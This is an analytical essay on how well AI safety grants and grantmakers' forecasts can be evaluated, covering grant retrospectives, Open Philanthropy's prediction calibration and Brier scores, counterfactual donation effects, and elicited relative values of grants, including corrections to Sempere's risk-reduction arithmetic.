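Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations. The success rate is therefore 48% if every grant with little information failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere relied mainly on quick internet searches, and when he followed up on some grantees, he found that he had missed work that was unpublished or hard to find.

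One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere could count the views but could not tell whether they led anyone to become a researcher or donor, which is how the grant would reduce risk.

The overall success rate is also hard to judge, because many failures could result from either backing risky projects or poor judgement. Sempere found the rate a little disappointing but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He also found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better, which is more useful because a grantmaker can act on it.

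Later reviewers would also have gaps in their evidence. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues list 327 grants paid by the Long-Term Future Fund between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on theirs. Outsiders can't tell whether those unpublished grants did worse than the rest. Privacy is still a fair reason to withhold reports, and Sempere kept most of his own assessments private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks.

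Funders' own reviews usually feature successes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that because most of the value of giving comes from a few hits, looking at several successes, such as Timaeus, can prove the worth of its programme. A few hits could justify all the spending, but showing that they did requires estimating what they were worth, adding up what the failures cost and asking what would have happened otherwise. Richardson gives a more modest account in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. He includes grants that were poor fits, and says that Manifund's donors were the first to fund Timaeus, not the largest, and that getting money there months earlier was valuable. A later $160 million grant shows that another funder shared their opinion of the researchers, but not that the research has made AI safer.

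### Funders' records as forecasters

Open Philanthropy asked staff to attach predictions to their grants, for example that a grantee would hire analysts within three months or that staff would want to renew the grant. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all causes and scored 743 of them as true or false (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*).

The predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events staff gave a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. But only slightly more than half of the eight predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true. This suggests staff were overconfident at that level, though eight predictions are too few to show by how much.

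Calibration alone is not very informative, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving every event the same probability, equal to the average frequency of such events. The Brier score also rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on different questions.

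Prieto notes that staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes, and that more careful work might not be worth their time. The record has other weaknesses. The same person usually made and scored each prediction, and 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, many because the grant was still active. GiveWell had results for a similarly small share of its grant forecasts, 198 of the 660 it made from 2021 to 2023, and thought the forecasts still needed a lot of work to be useful.

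Funders can use such records to check whether a grantmaker judges people and projects well over a few years, but can learn little from them about the probabilities that matter most in catastrophe models. An event with a one in 10,000 chance should occur about once in 10,000 forecasts, but Open Philanthropy had scored only 743. Funders can't rely on old forecasts about distant events instead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that many past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead were too imprecise to score.

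A forecast also has to isolate the donation's effect. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, points out that donors give to projects that look promising, so a donation is itself a sign that the project will succeed. Suppose funded projects succeed 60% of the time and unfunded ones 20%. If the funded projects would have succeeded 55% of the time without the money, the money added five percentage points, not the 40 that separate the two groups.

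In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch used AI to forecast results for several AI safety organisations at different funding levels. For Forethought, success means that by the end of 2028, two documents from governments or leading AI companies cite its new work as a basis for action. This criterion is clear enough to score, but it may miss real influence. For example, several AI companies already use tools from another group, Transluce, without naming it publicly, and the forecast counts only documented use.

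Even a perfectly clear outcome tests only the forecast for the case that occurred. If a project receives $100,000 and succeeds, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded without the money. A funder could investigate this by choosing at random among applications near its funding threshold and later comparing the funded and unfunded applicants. With a few dozen grants, the comparison would detect only large effects, but it would be better evidence than any of the reviews above.

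### Asking several people about the same grant

If two people's separate estimates of the same grant differ widely, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine grants relative to one another. Most used two methods. They compared grants in pairs, and they also grouped similar grants and compared each group with a common standard, a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

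The five researchers who used both methods often contradicted themselves, and 19 of their 45 pairs of 90% ranges did not overlap. If someone gives a grant's value a 90% range of 10 to 100 units with one method and 500 to 1,000 with the other, at least one of those ranges is far too narrow.

About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates, which mostly agreed. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the politics of AI, all six ranges overlapped. But one ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything, and another researcher's ran from −16 to 54, meaning they thought the grant might have done harm. Sempere treats the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy. The researchers may have learned from one another or given in to the most confident speaker, and all had read his summary of the grants beforehand. He suggests having a separate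 group make its own estimates, which would be a much better test.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a larger survey, which asked people with experience in AI alignment or grantmaking to value different results relative to one extra technical safety researcher. The median value per researcher, based on 50 of the 61 responses, was $125,000, though answers varied widely. That is four to ten times Arb's middle estimates of what AI Safety Camp spends to produce one researcher. The camp would be a bargain if its additional researchers were as good as the one described in the survey, but that was a typical graduate of a programme like MATS, and another $30,000 for the camp might attract someone weaker.

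In the survey, a five-point improvement in American AI policy was also worth about as much as 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. One commenter with a policy background found this absurd. Another said he would probably take the videos, because he didn't think small differences in policy mattered much. Respondents with technical experience and those with policy experience gave similar answers overall, so professional background doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Part of it comes from the question, since few people have a clear idea of what a five-point improvement in policy would be.

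Explicit calculations are easier to check. For the Oxford researchers, later known as GovAI, Sempere also tried estimating the reduction in existential risk step by step. He assumed:

- a 12% chance that somebody builds AGI before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain
- a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it in that case
- an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI

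He reported a reduction of 8.1 basis points, but 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 is 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points. He appears to have also multiplied by the original 50%, which the five-point increase already takes into account.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges, lowered his guess for GovAI's effect and reported 52 basis points. Multiplying the averages of his ranges gives only about 5, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. He wasn't surprised that his reported figure was six times his first estimate, because he expected such estimates to vary by about a factor of ten. With the arithmetic corrected, the second estimate is about a third of the first.
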